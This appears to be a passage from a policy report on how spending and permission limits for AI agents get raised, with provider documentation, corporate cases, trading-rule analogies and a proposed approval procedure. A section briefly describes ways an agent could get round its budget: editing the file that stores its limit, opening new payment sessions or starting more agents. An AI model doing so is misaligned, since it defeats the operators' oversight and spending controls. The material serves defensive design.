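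| What to record | Expected if limits are eroding | Expected if people have earned grounds for trust and monitor instead |
|---|---|---|
| When people turn on auto-approval | After a burst of requests or close to a deadline | After checking the agent's work and finding few errors |
| Which actions they exempt | Those that cause the most requests | Those that are low-risk or easy to undo |
| What they do after the agent causes damage | Leave the settings as they were | Require approval again, at least for similar actions |
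| Interruptions per hour of the agent's work | Fewer with experience | As many or more with experience |
| Harmful actions they stop in time | Fewer than with manual approval | At least as many as with manual approval |

Companies that make agents probably already have much of the data for the first four rows. The last row matters most. Its data has to come from an experiment, because ordinary records contain few harmful actions and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

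An experiment could be modeled on Anthropic's test with hired testers. Half the testers would decide whether to approve each action, and the other half would leave auto-approval on and watch the agent, with instructions to stop it if anything looked wrong. Both groups would encounter a simulated dangerous action. With 1,053 testers, the number Anthropic hired, the experiment could probably detect a difference if one group caught 14% of dangerous actions and the other caught 21%.

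The experiment should include some actions that take effect instantly, since someone watching can't stop a deletion that finishes in a fraction of a second. Monitoring can replace approval only where somebody can interrupt or reverse the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, which favours monitoring for most work. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

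## How spending and resource limits on AI agents are raised

The evidence on raising resource limits comes from product documentation and reported cases. These show what operators can do when an agent reaches a limit and what some have done, but not how often. The cases also lean towards large overruns, because companies whose agents stay within budget rarely make the news.

### Limits that operators set themselves

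GitHub Copilot's command-line coding agent makes it very easy to get past a spending limit. Its session cap, which GitHub introduced in July 2026, ends unattended runs, but if a user is present it only prompts them for a higher number. One command changes the cap and another removes it. GitHub recommends a cap of more than 30 credits (30 cents), because most calls to the model cost more than 20. A developer who starts near that minimum will see the prompt after about two calls, and could soon get used to typing a higher number without thinking.

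Companies can also build Copilot's agent into their own software. According to GitHub's *Configure a session limit*, that software can receive a notice whenever someone changes the limit, the agent uses it up or the user answers the prompt. The main fields in these notices include the amounts and the user's choice, but no reason. Every code sample that sets a limit also automatically approves all the agent's permission requests. The samples are only meant to illustrate the limit, but a developer who copied one would have a spending limit and no permission limits.

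AgentCore payments, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets agents pay for things. The operator first opens a payment session with an expiry time and an optional budget, such as $100 for 60 minutes. AgentCore checks each payment against the budget before signing it. According to Amazon's own description, reposted by HKU SPACE as *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, these checks run outside the agent's code, so a faulty agent can't skip them.

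AWS's *Create a payment session* shows how to open a session and check its balance, but not how to raise a running session's budget. An operator who wants the agent to continue can open another session with its own budget and expiry time, so no single raise becomes permanent. But ten sessions of $100 add up to $1,000, and an optional setting opens or reuses sessions automatically with a default budget. The budget therefore protects the operator only if somebody controls who or what can open new sessions.

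In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, employees have monthly limits and can ask for more. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the approver sees the person's usage, current limit and written justification. The approver can change the amount, and can make the raise permanent or let it expire at the end of the usage period. If the usage period is a calendar month, a temporary raise lasts about four weeks when granted on the 2nd but only a day or two when granted on the 30th.

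A limit in ChatGPT Enterprise can also rise without a request. A user who belongs to several groups gets the highest of the groups' limits, unless an administrator has set an individual limit. Adding an employee to a group for an unrelated reason can therefore raise their limit without anyone considering the change.

Anthropic's equivalent requires less information. A request for a higher limit in Claude Enterprise contains neither an amount nor a reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*. The administrator normally sees the employee's limit and spending so far that month, and chooses the new amount. If the administrator refuses, the button for requesting more disappears for 30 days. This stops people from asking repeatedly, but also makes it harder for an employee who has a better case a week later to ask again.

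Claude Enterprise's records would make these decisions hard to review. They show who asked, who decided and when, but the summary of the employee's spending disappears from the request after the decision, and a new individual limit overwrites the old one. A later reviewer would need other records to see what the limit had been or how much the employee had spent.

Companies that build their own agents usually pay for the model through an API, which lets their software call it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a message and let spending continue, from hard limits, which make requests fail. Anyone with permission to manage the settings can raise or remove a hard limit, and the agent can continue once the change has spread through OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar arrangement. These limits stop the agent, but a developer who also manages the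 account can raise them in about a minute on a settings page.

Google lets its Gemini API customers cap each project's monthly spending. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that the cap is enforced with a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. An agent stuck in a loop that costs $90 an hour could therefore overspend by about $15. According to Google's *Billing*, moving a project to a different billing account keeps its cap but resets its recorded spending to zero. A project that has used up a $500 cap could then spend another $500 in the same month without anyone raising the cap.

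In this table, "none" and "no" mean that the documentation describes no such feature:

| Limit | When the agent or user reaches it | Who can raise it | Delay | Reason required | Does the raise expire? | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, per session | Soft if a user is present; ends an unattended run | The user | None | None | With the session | Changes to the limit, answers to the prompt |
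| AgentCore payments, per session | Hard within the session | Anyone able to open a new session | None | None | At a set time | Budget, amount spent, status |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, per employee | Hard for the employee | Owners, administrators, some group managers | Until someone approves | Approver sees a justification | Optional | Pending requests with usage and justification |
| Claude Enterprise, per employee | Hard for the employee | Administrators | Until someone approves | None | No | Who asked, who decided, when |
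| OpenAI API | Alert, or hard if switched on | Anyone with permission to manage the settings | Time for the change to spread | None | No | Not described |
| Claude API, customer's own limit | Hard | Whoever manages billing | None | None | No | Not described |
| Gemini API, per project | Hard, after about ten minutes | Project editors, owners and administrators | None | None | No | Not described |

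None of these products has a fixed cooling-off delay like the one British gambling companies must impose, so an operator who wants one has to add it. ChatGPT Enterprise makes this fairly easy, because administrators can send requests to their own form.

AWS's general guidance on agents, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, recommends requiring approval before giving an agent expensive new tools or a costlier model, but it has no similar procedure for raising the agent's budget. It is stricter about setting limits, recommending separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, all enforced outside the agent. It also recommends slowing an agent down as its daily budget runs low, and stopping it only if a session is out of control.

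Records become harder to use when an agent pays other companies, because each company sees only its own part of the transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show which limits a user approved and what information each party received. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the protocol doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records. Luitel adds that an agent instructed only to search today may still hold a valid authorisation to buy that was granted weeks ago.

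### Ceilings that rise with spending

Providers also set their own ceilings and raise them as a customer's account develops. Anthropic's standard monthly cap on API spending is $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. It assigns tiers automatically based on usage history and account standing.

Google publishes more exact conditions. According to its billing page in April 2026, a new paying customer could spend $250 a month. The limit rose to $2,000 once the customer had paid $100 and three days had passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 after $1,000 in payments and 30 days. Google usually applies an upgrade within ten minutes. A customer's limit can therefore grow eightyfold in about a month without the customer asking for it.

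At OpenAI, the automatic increases mainly affect speed. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers as their total credit purchases reach certain thresholds, and higher tiers generally allow more requests and tokens per minute. OpenAI sets a separate monthly usage limit for each customer. But a higher rate still lets a faulty agent spend more before anybody notices.

Providers raise these limits based on whether the customer pays their bills. That is a reasonable concern for a provider, but a payment record is almost no evidence of whether the customer's agents work. Money spent on an agent in a retry loop counts towards Google's thresholds just as money spent on useful work does. An operator who relies on the provider's ceiling as a safeguard is therefore relying on a limit that spending can raise.

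According to Tom's Hardware, an attacker found a public web service that a Google Cloud customer named Davies had published months earlier and used it to send requests at Davies's expense. The account began in a tier with a $2,000 limit, but Google upgraded it automatically and without notice. By the time a budget alert arrived the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card, and it charged another A$15,000 while Davies was talking to support. The attacker was a person, but Google would have raised the limit in the same way for a runaway AI agent.

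A ceiling that fails to rise can also do damage. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports spending nearly $2,000 in total while remaining in the $250 tier. When the customer reached the $250 monthly ceiling, their live service stopped working until the next billing cycle. Customers can't change these ceilings themselves and normally rely on an automatic upgrade, which had failed in this case.

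Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says customers can request an increase once they are using at least half of their current limits. Customers who ask at that point still have time to check what the agent has been doing. If they wait until a service has failed, they mostly want it working again.

Operators can protect themselves by setting their own lower cap, which the automatic upgrades don't change. A prepaid balance protects them less because providers offer to refill it automatically, and once refills are on, it limits spending only if a separate monthly cap applies. Google recommends automatic refills to avoid interruptions, and Anthropic offers them to individual subscribers, along with the option of an unlimited monthly budget.

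### Competing to use more

In 2025 and early 2026, some large companies encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. These practices give employees a reason to want higher limits even if no task requires them. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards, and Meta is among the companies that now cap staff use, according to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*.

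Uber told staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by usage, The American Bazaar reports. In April 2026, its chief technology officer said the company had spent its AI budget for the whole year in four months. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent. Employees can exceed this limit with permission.

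Uber's annual budget evidently did not stop anyone from spending, so it was a forecast rather than a limit. It was probably a poor forecast. Willison (2026), commenting on the Bloomberg story, notes that Uber would have set it in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The poor forecast is a good reason to revise the budget, but it doesn't show that the extra spending was worthwhile.

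Uber's executives gave mixed signals about whether AI agents were worth their cost. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief executive said autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code. But that share measures how much the agents are used, not the value of the code, and Landymore reports that another Uber executive saw no clear productivity gains to justify the cost.

The new cap also applies to each tool separately, so an employee who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000 a month without asking anyone. The Spanish gambler with accounts at several companies similarly has a separate limit at each.

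The US Army's chief information officer announced unlimited AI tokens in May 2026, removing the limits instead of raising them. But by mid-June the shared pool was empty and the Army "had to re-establish limits", according to an email quoted in Ars Technica's *Unlimited AI tokens aren't unlimited after all* (2026). The Army seems to have removed the limits because of pressure to increase adoption. In early June, defence officials were celebrating that nearly half of their department's 3.5 million employees used AI at work.

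When units share a pool of tokens without individual limits, heavy use by one can leave nothing for another whose work matters more. Suhy (2026), the chief technology officer of Greystones Group, argues that the Pentagon should decide how to allocate tokens before it buys them. An allocation would also give it some basis for judging requests for more.

### When the work stops

Deadlines appear mainly in developers' own accounts. In *GitHub Copilot CLI*, Alazhari describes hitting Claude Code's five-hour usage limit halfway through rewriting part of a program, with a deadline approaching, and turning to GitHub's agent as a backup. Anthropic had set that limit, so switching didn't break any rule the developer had set. But the same switch would get around an employer's cap if the cap covered only one tool.

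People may also raise a limit because they think something is broken. In *Cursor CLI seems aborting when Generating…*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users try to work out why the agent keeps stopping. One had reached a monthly budget and reports that adjusting it "fixed" the problem. The user doesn't say whether they checked what had used up the money. Someone who thinks they are repairing a fault has little reason to check, so a clear message that the agent has reached its budget would help.

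### Budgets that may have been worth raising

The case for generous budgets rests mostly on executives' accounts of their own companies. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had a prepaid balance that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He was at dinner when he noticed that a weekend coding session had cost him $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). Many Maxio employees have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but Jenkins does not.

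Jenkins thinks the gains from AI outweigh such losses, and credits it with letting Maxio grow without hiring as fast as before. He may be right about the company as a whole, but an overall gain can't justify any particular raise. Suppose a company's agents cost $10,000 a month and save it $50,000. Giving another $1,000 to an agent that keeps repeating a mistake still wastes $1,000. Jenkins himself says some of the money went on the agent's errors, and he responded by sending simpler tasks to cheaper models.

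Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing altogether: "Overspending is recoverable next quarter, but being left behind isn't." Cohen cites several $60,000-a-year marketing jobs that were replaced by one much better-paid person working with agents. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a large company deciding whether an engineer may spend another $500. It is much less so for somebody in Davies's position, and it doesn't apply to permission limits that prevent an agent from deleting records. Cohen also doesn't compare the result with what the same team would have achieved on a smaller budget.

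None of these accounts measures what the extra money from a particular raise achieved. An operator could collect that evidence fairly easily by writing down what a raise is meant to achieve and checking afterwards whether it did.

*AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) summarises a leaked memo under which Accenture, a consulting company, pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month. Under the memo, any further use needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Some employees had reportedly been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture denies that it has set a firm monthly limit and says the $29 only illustrated one part of its funding approach.

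When a raise is charged to the project, whoever approves it also pays for it and probably knows what the work is worth. This is better than having an approver who sees only a name and an amount. But a project leader with a client waiting also has the strongest reason to approve the raise without checking it, so charging the project protects better against pointless use than against hasty approval.

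Other companies have cut allowances. According to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026), an article on a small trade site, Apple reduced some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October. The lower allowance still comes to $4,200 over 21 working days, almost three times what Uber allows for one tool. The engineers' work may differ enough to explain the gap, or both companies may have picked round numbers.

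### How often operators raise a limit after reaching it

Neither the providers' documentation nor the news reports on these companies include a figure for how often operators raise a budget after an agent reaches it, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest figure comes from a survey by WitnessAI, which sells AI security software. Lichtenberg reports its finding that 68% of American companies had at least some AI projects run over budget in the past year. That figure covers AI projects of every kind, not just agents, and doesn't distinguish companies that approved more money from those that noticed the overrun only when the bill arrived.

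Many companies could work out how often they raise a limit once an employee reaches it. Claude Enterprise lets administrators list all requests for higher limits by outcome, and software built on Copilot can record every answer to the prompt. Companies would also need to count the people who reach a limit and never ask for more. Suppose 60 employees reach their limit in a month, 45 ask for more and 40 get it. The company has approved 89% of requests but raised only 67% of the limits that employees reached. To tell whether those 40 raises were erosion, it would also need a record of what each approver knew at the time, which is the information most likely to be missing.

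## A procedure for raising limits and the evidence for each part

Like AI agents, trading algorithms commit a firm's money faster than anyone can watch. Financial regulators therefore require firms to cap what an algorithm can order, and they have rules for when a cap blocks an order the firm still wants to place. These rules are the closest thing in existing law to rules for raising an agent's limits.

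### What trading rules require

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets technical standards for algorithmic trading. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to set a maximum value and size for each order, a range of acceptable prices and a cap on the number of messages sent to an exchange. A firm can override these controls to submit a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The override does not change the limit, which will block the next order that exceeds it.

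To prevent loops, the same chapter requires firms to count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar counter would catch many AI agents in retry loops long before they used up a generous budget.

In the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, *Pre-trade and post-trade controls* similarly requires British exchanges to reject an order once it breaches a limit and to monitor their controls with a delay of no more than five seconds. By contrast, Google's cap on Gemini spending takes effect after about ten minutes.

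The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that stop orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives staff views and is not law, explains how brokers may change those thresholds. A broker may raise a threshold after it has blocked an order if the circumstances justify it, but should follow its supervisory procedures and record the reasons. Only the broker can change a threshold during the day, so a customer whose orders have been blocked cannot raise it. The broker should also be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, which it could not do for one set so high that it never blocks an order.

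FINRA, which supervises American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms let staff change thresholds during the day without approval, kept no record of the justification, or did not make sure that temporary increases were reversed. Others let an exchange set their thresholds, much like an operator who relies on a provider's automatically rising ceiling. FINRA's examples of good practice include regularly testing the software that reverses temporary increases.

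These rules show what regulators think firms can manage, but not whether firms with strict procedures for exceptions lose less money. FINRA also does not say how many firms fell short.

### What official guidance on agents adds

Government guidance from 2026 on AI agents covers permissions much more than budgets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to bar agents from changing their own privileges, log and audit every privilege change, and revoke extra privileges as soon as a task is finished. People, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

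The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests that a change in an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review, while a reworded prompt can get a lighter one. It also recommends that permissions generally expire after a set time or at the end of a session. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

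The Singaporean framework also describes how companies apply these ideas. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin, so last month's ceiling never carries over by default. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, is less consistent. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, even though shell commands can do more damage. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious.

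Advice for individuals is simpler. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority tells users to avoid "always allow" and to review regularly which services an agent can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace the interim advice Britain's cyber-security centre issued in August.

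None of this guidance appears to recommend a fixed wait before raising a limit or specify who should approve a larger budget. Operators have to decide both from other evidence.

### The procedure in outline

The procedure below is for a company where several teams run agents. Each agent's baseline is the limit the company last reviewed on an ordinary working day. The times and multiples are illustrative guesses that a company should adjust to its own costs.

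In the last column, "direct" means the evidence comes from the use of AI agents. "By analogy" means it comes from trials, records or documented cases in another field. "Judgement only" means the case rests on reasoning or on official practice whose effects nobody has measured.

| Part | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten at once, loosen later | Anyone on the team can lower a limit immediately; a raise has to meet the conditions below | By analogy, weak |
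| A delay that grows with the raise | Up to 1.5 times the baseline: no wait once approved. Up to 3 times: the next working day. Above that: two working days | Judgement only |
| An approver who does not gain | Somebody outside the project who runs similar agents | By analogy, mixed |
| A written reason | Work done, work left and what the last of the money bought, where colleagues can read it | By analogy, fairly strong |
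| Automatic expiry | The limit returns to the baseline when the task ends, or after seven days | By analogy, with a few direct cases |
| An emergency path | The person on duty can grant up to the baseline again for four hours; somebody else reviews it the next working day | By analogy |
| An upper bound | Five times the baseline, which the team cannot change | By analogy, weak |
| No self-approval | An agent can ask for a raise but cannot grant one or edit its own limit | Direct for the risk, judgement for the remedy |

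A developer working alone has no colleague to ask but can still use the delay, the written reason, the expiry and a cap set in a separate account.

### Waiting, and what it costs

If people can tighten a limit at once, nobody needs permission to stop a faulty agent. Most European gambling rules allow immediate tightening, and Allcott and colleagues also made people wait until the next day for a looser phone limit. The support is weak, however, because neither case isolates the effect of the delay.

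Nobody has tested a delay that grows with the size of the raise. The argument for it is that the possible loss grows with the raise, while an hour of waiting costs the same regardless. If an operator raises a daily limit from $500 to $750, a faulty agent can waste at most another $250 that day, so a wait that costs $200 in idle work makes little sense. Raising the limit to $2,000 instead adds $1,500 a day of exposure, so a wait is easier to justify, provided it stops enough bad raises to cover its cost.

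The delay should depend on how far the requested limit is above the baseline, not above the current limit. Otherwise a team could raise a $500 limit by half three times and reach $1,687.50 without waiting. If the delay is measured from the baseline, the team has to wait until the next working day for the second raise and two working days for the third. The requester should also have to confirm the request after the wait, as bet365's customers do, so that requests that are no longer needed lapse.

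Any version of the rule will lose some output, because it will sometimes delay useful work without preventing any harm. A company can reduce this loss by having the software warn the team when an agent has used 70% of its limit, so that the team can request an increase while the agent is still running. It can also slow the agent down as the agent nears the limit. AWS recommends this, and warns that treating cost controls and autonomy as mutually exclusive leads companies to either restrict an agent too much or let it spend without limit.

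People who expect to wait for a raise may also ask for a very high limit at the start. The SEC staff's approach helps because it requires a reason for the threshold itself as well as for changes to it. A company could set each new agent's limit by guesswork, then reset it after a month to about twice what the agent usually spends in a day. This suggestion also rests on judgement alone. The resulting limit will stop the agent more often than a generous one would, and each stoppage takes up somebody's time.

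### Who approves, and what they look at

The approver should not gain from raising the limit. Credit Suisse's trading business and Sweden's gambling companies show how an approver who stands to gain can fail, but not that a disinterested one succeeds. Two bodies of research suggest that a second approval often achieves little.

Evidence on outside approval comes from DORA, a research programme on software development that now belongs to Google. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that teams whose changes needed approval from an outside manager or board released software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures. These findings come from surveys, so a benefit could be hidden if companies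 with riskier systems add more approvals. Software teams can also test a change automatically and reverse it, whereas an agent can't take back money it has spent. Still, the findings are a good reason not to send every request to raise a limit to a committee.

The other concerns nurses, who often have to check each other's work before giving a drug. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and found insufficient evidence that it leads to fewer errors than a single check. An observational study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) at a children's hospital suggests why. Nurses usually did the second check when the rules required it, but hardly ever independently. The second nurse typically already knew the first nurse's answer, and these checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

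An approver who first reads the message "need $2,000, launch on Monday" is in the same position as that second nurse. The approver could instead read the agent's log and estimate the cost of the remaining work before looking at the amount requested. Nobody has tested this on limit raises, but it takes only a few minutes and makes the second opinion more independent. The approver has to be able to read the log, so the table specifies somebody who runs similar agents. A finance manager who has no stake in the project but doesn't understand the agent would have little to add.

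Some approvers will sign everything anyway. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how quickly they answer, because few rejections and very short times may be signs of rubber-stamping, though they may also mean the requests are good. A company can find out by occasionally planting a request that should be rejected, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. One example is a request for more money for an agent whose log shows the same error 40 times. An approver who approves most of these requests provides little protection, even if the approvals are carefully documented.

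Requiring a written reason for raising a limit has the best support of any part of the procedure. The support comes from the antibiotic trial by Meeker and colleagues, in which the benefit shrank once the requirement ended, so the requirement has to be permanent. The form should require facts that somebody can check and should not include a list of ready-made reasons.

A form is of little use if nobody reads it. FINRA's examples of good practice include a separate review of the reasons staff gave for releasing blocked orders. If a company raises limits 40 times a month, reviewing ten of those raises for 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours. The company should name a reviewer and set that time aside, because otherwise nobody is responsible for reading the log. The log also has to record the old limit, the new limit and what the approver saw. Agents should not be able to alter it,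 and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete records until a person has approved it.

### Expiry, emergencies and the upper bound

Expiry dates deal with exceptions that remain in place after the reason for them has gone, such as Archegos's margin concessions and the Cursor user's disabled deletion protection. The Cursor case is direct evidence, but it is a single report. FINRA's findings also show that people cannot be relied on to reverse a temporary increase by hand, so the software should do it. A renewal should count as a new request and require another review of the log, because a team that can renew a raise with one click can dismiss the expiry date like any other prompt.

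The emergency path exists because a hard limit can do harm, as it did in the Philadelphia drug trial. A small extension for a few hours lets urgent work continue while somebody investigates the cause. The review on the next working day is meant to keep the path from becoming routine, as emergency access became in the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied. If a team uses the emergency path more than, say, twice a month, either the baseline is too low or people are avoiding the ordinary procedure.

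This works only if someone is available to approve requests at night. IMDA recommends refusing by default when no approver can be reached, which is right for an agent that is about to delete records. But refusing may be more dangerous than approving when an agent keeps a payment system running, so the company needs a second person on call.

An upper bound limits the damage if every other part fails. The evidence from gambling maximums is weak, but a bound that Google's automatic upgrades could not raise would have limited Davies's loss. People outside the team can change the bound, but only at a scheduled review, not while an agent is waiting.

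The bound also has to apply to the total across all providers. SEC staff note that a broker can divide a customer's credit limit between exchanges if the parts add up to the overall limit. Uber caps each tool separately but has no overall limit.

Strict limits may push people towards tools the company has not approved. A developer who reaches a cap at work can continue on a personal account, where the company has no limits and no log, much as some gamblers move to another site. According to Hennis, the Spanish authority says employees should use only authorised assistants and should never connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. This rule is necessary, but a person with a deadline may well break it if the approved route takes two days. Small raises without a wait probably do more than the rule to keep people on approved tools. The company can ask a few people each month what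 they did after a refusal, and check whether expense claims for AI subscriptions go up when requests for higher limits go down.

### Keeping the agent out of the decision

Work by Michael and Roesner and by Anthropic found that agents and automated reviewers sometimes misjudge what people have allowed. This is direct evidence of the risk in letting agents raise their own limits, although no study has compared agents that can approve their own raises with agents that cannot.

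An agent's limit has to be stored where the agent cannot write, and everything the agent starts should draw on the same budget. Otherwise, even an agent that cannot press the "approve" button could edit the file that stores its limit, open a new payment session with a fresh budget, or start ten more agents, each with its own budget. Dayos, one of the companies in the Singaporean framework, keeps its support agent away from all permission changes.

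A separate AI model can still help to screen requests, since Anthropic's reviewer caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. It would be sensible to let the model reject a request to raise a limit or pass it to a person, but not approve it, because the model's mistakes would then usually cause only delays. A company might reasonably let the model approve very small raises after comparing its decisions with those of careful reviewers.

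### A request on a Friday evening

Suppose a company is moving 5,000 help articles to a new website that opens on Monday at 9 a.m. An agent converts them under a limit of $500 a day, which is also its baseline. At 6:40 p.m. on Friday, it reaches the limit and stops. The team leader asks for $2,000 a day and writes, "Agent blocked, launch on Monday."

The form rejects this reason because it contains no figures, so the team leader gets them from the log. The approver, who runs agents for another department, reads the same log before looking at the amount.

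| What the log shows | Articles | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Converted, with checks passed | 1,150 | $345 |
| Failed repeatedly because of complicated tables | 12 | $155 |
| Not yet started, at 30 cents each | 3,838 | About $1,150 |

The agent spent almost a third of Friday's money on 12 articles. It should skip any article that fails three times and leave it for a person, a small version of the EU's rule on repeated executions. The rest of the job will cost about $1,150. Under the ordinary limit, the agent could spend $1,000 over Saturday and Sunday and finish early on Monday morning, which would leave no time for anybody to check the result before the launch.

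The approver grants $750 a day for Saturday and Sunday only. This is 1.5 times the baseline, so there is no wait. At 200 articles an hour, the agent would finish on Sunday morning and the team would have most of the day for checks. The limit returns to $500 automatically at midnight on Sunday.

If the company had granted the original request at once, a faulty agent could have spent another $1,500 on Friday night and $2,000 on each day of the weekend, or $5,500 in total. The smaller raise limits it to $1,500. The higher limit would also have remained in place the following week, when no launch was coming.

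If the log had shown the agent overwriting published articles, the approver should have refused any raise and stopped the agent. If the remaining work had really needed $2,000 a day, the full raise would have taken effect on Tuesday evening, too late for the launch. The procedure would then have delayed some articles, and the team would have had to choose the most important ones for Monday. If the company then decided that two working days was too long to wait, it should change the rule the following week for every team, rather than on Friday evening for this one.

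A payment system failure would justify using the emergency path. The person on duty could grant another $500 for four hours after a quick look at the agent's last few steps, and a colleague would review the decision on Monday.

### Reading a quarter's log

The company keeps a record of every raise, and a reviewer examines ten of them each month. These invented figures cover one quarter:

| | July | August | September |
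|---|---|---|---|
| Times an agent reached its limit | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Raises requested | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Raises granted | 24 | 31 | 37 |
| Granted for less than the amount requested | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Median time the approver spent | 14 minutes | 6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Granted through the emergency path | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Raises that reached their expiry date | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| Of those, renewed without a new look at the log | 2 | 8 | 19 |
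| Reasons that the agent's log supported, out of ten sampled | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Typical starting limit for new agents, compared with their daily spending | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 6 times |

Agents reached their limits about as often in September as in July, so a heavier workload does not explain the other changes. In July, 60% of these stoppages led to a higher limit, and in September 90% did. This looks bad, but perhaps people had learned to ask only when they had a good case, and clearer forms had sped up approvals.

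The sample makes that explanation unlikely. The agent's log supported nine of ten reasons in July, seven in August and three in September. With samples this small, the fall to seven could easily be chance, but a fall from nine to three would be unusual if nothing had changed. That fall and the median of 50 seconds per decision suggest that approvers had stopped opening the logs.

Renewals without review are the clearest sign of erosion, because new evidence can't have justified them. They rose from 2 of 22 in July to 19 of 30 in September. The emergency path accounted for 8% of raises in July and 35% in September, which is hard to explain unless the company had many more emergencies. An agent whose limit starts at six times its usual spending will rarely reach it, so next quarter's log may show fewer stoppages and fewer raises even as the protection gets worse.

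The company should return the limits in the 19 unchecked renewals to their baselines, then find out who made the decisions and under what pressure. If ten of the 13 emergencies came from one job that runs every Friday, that job probably needs a higher baseline, which the company can set in a review on a quiet day. If two approvers made most of the fast decisions, they may have too many requests.

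If the September sample had supported nine of ten reasons, the same 90% would instead indicate that the limits were too low for the work. The company should then raise the baselines so that approvers have time for the doubtful requests.
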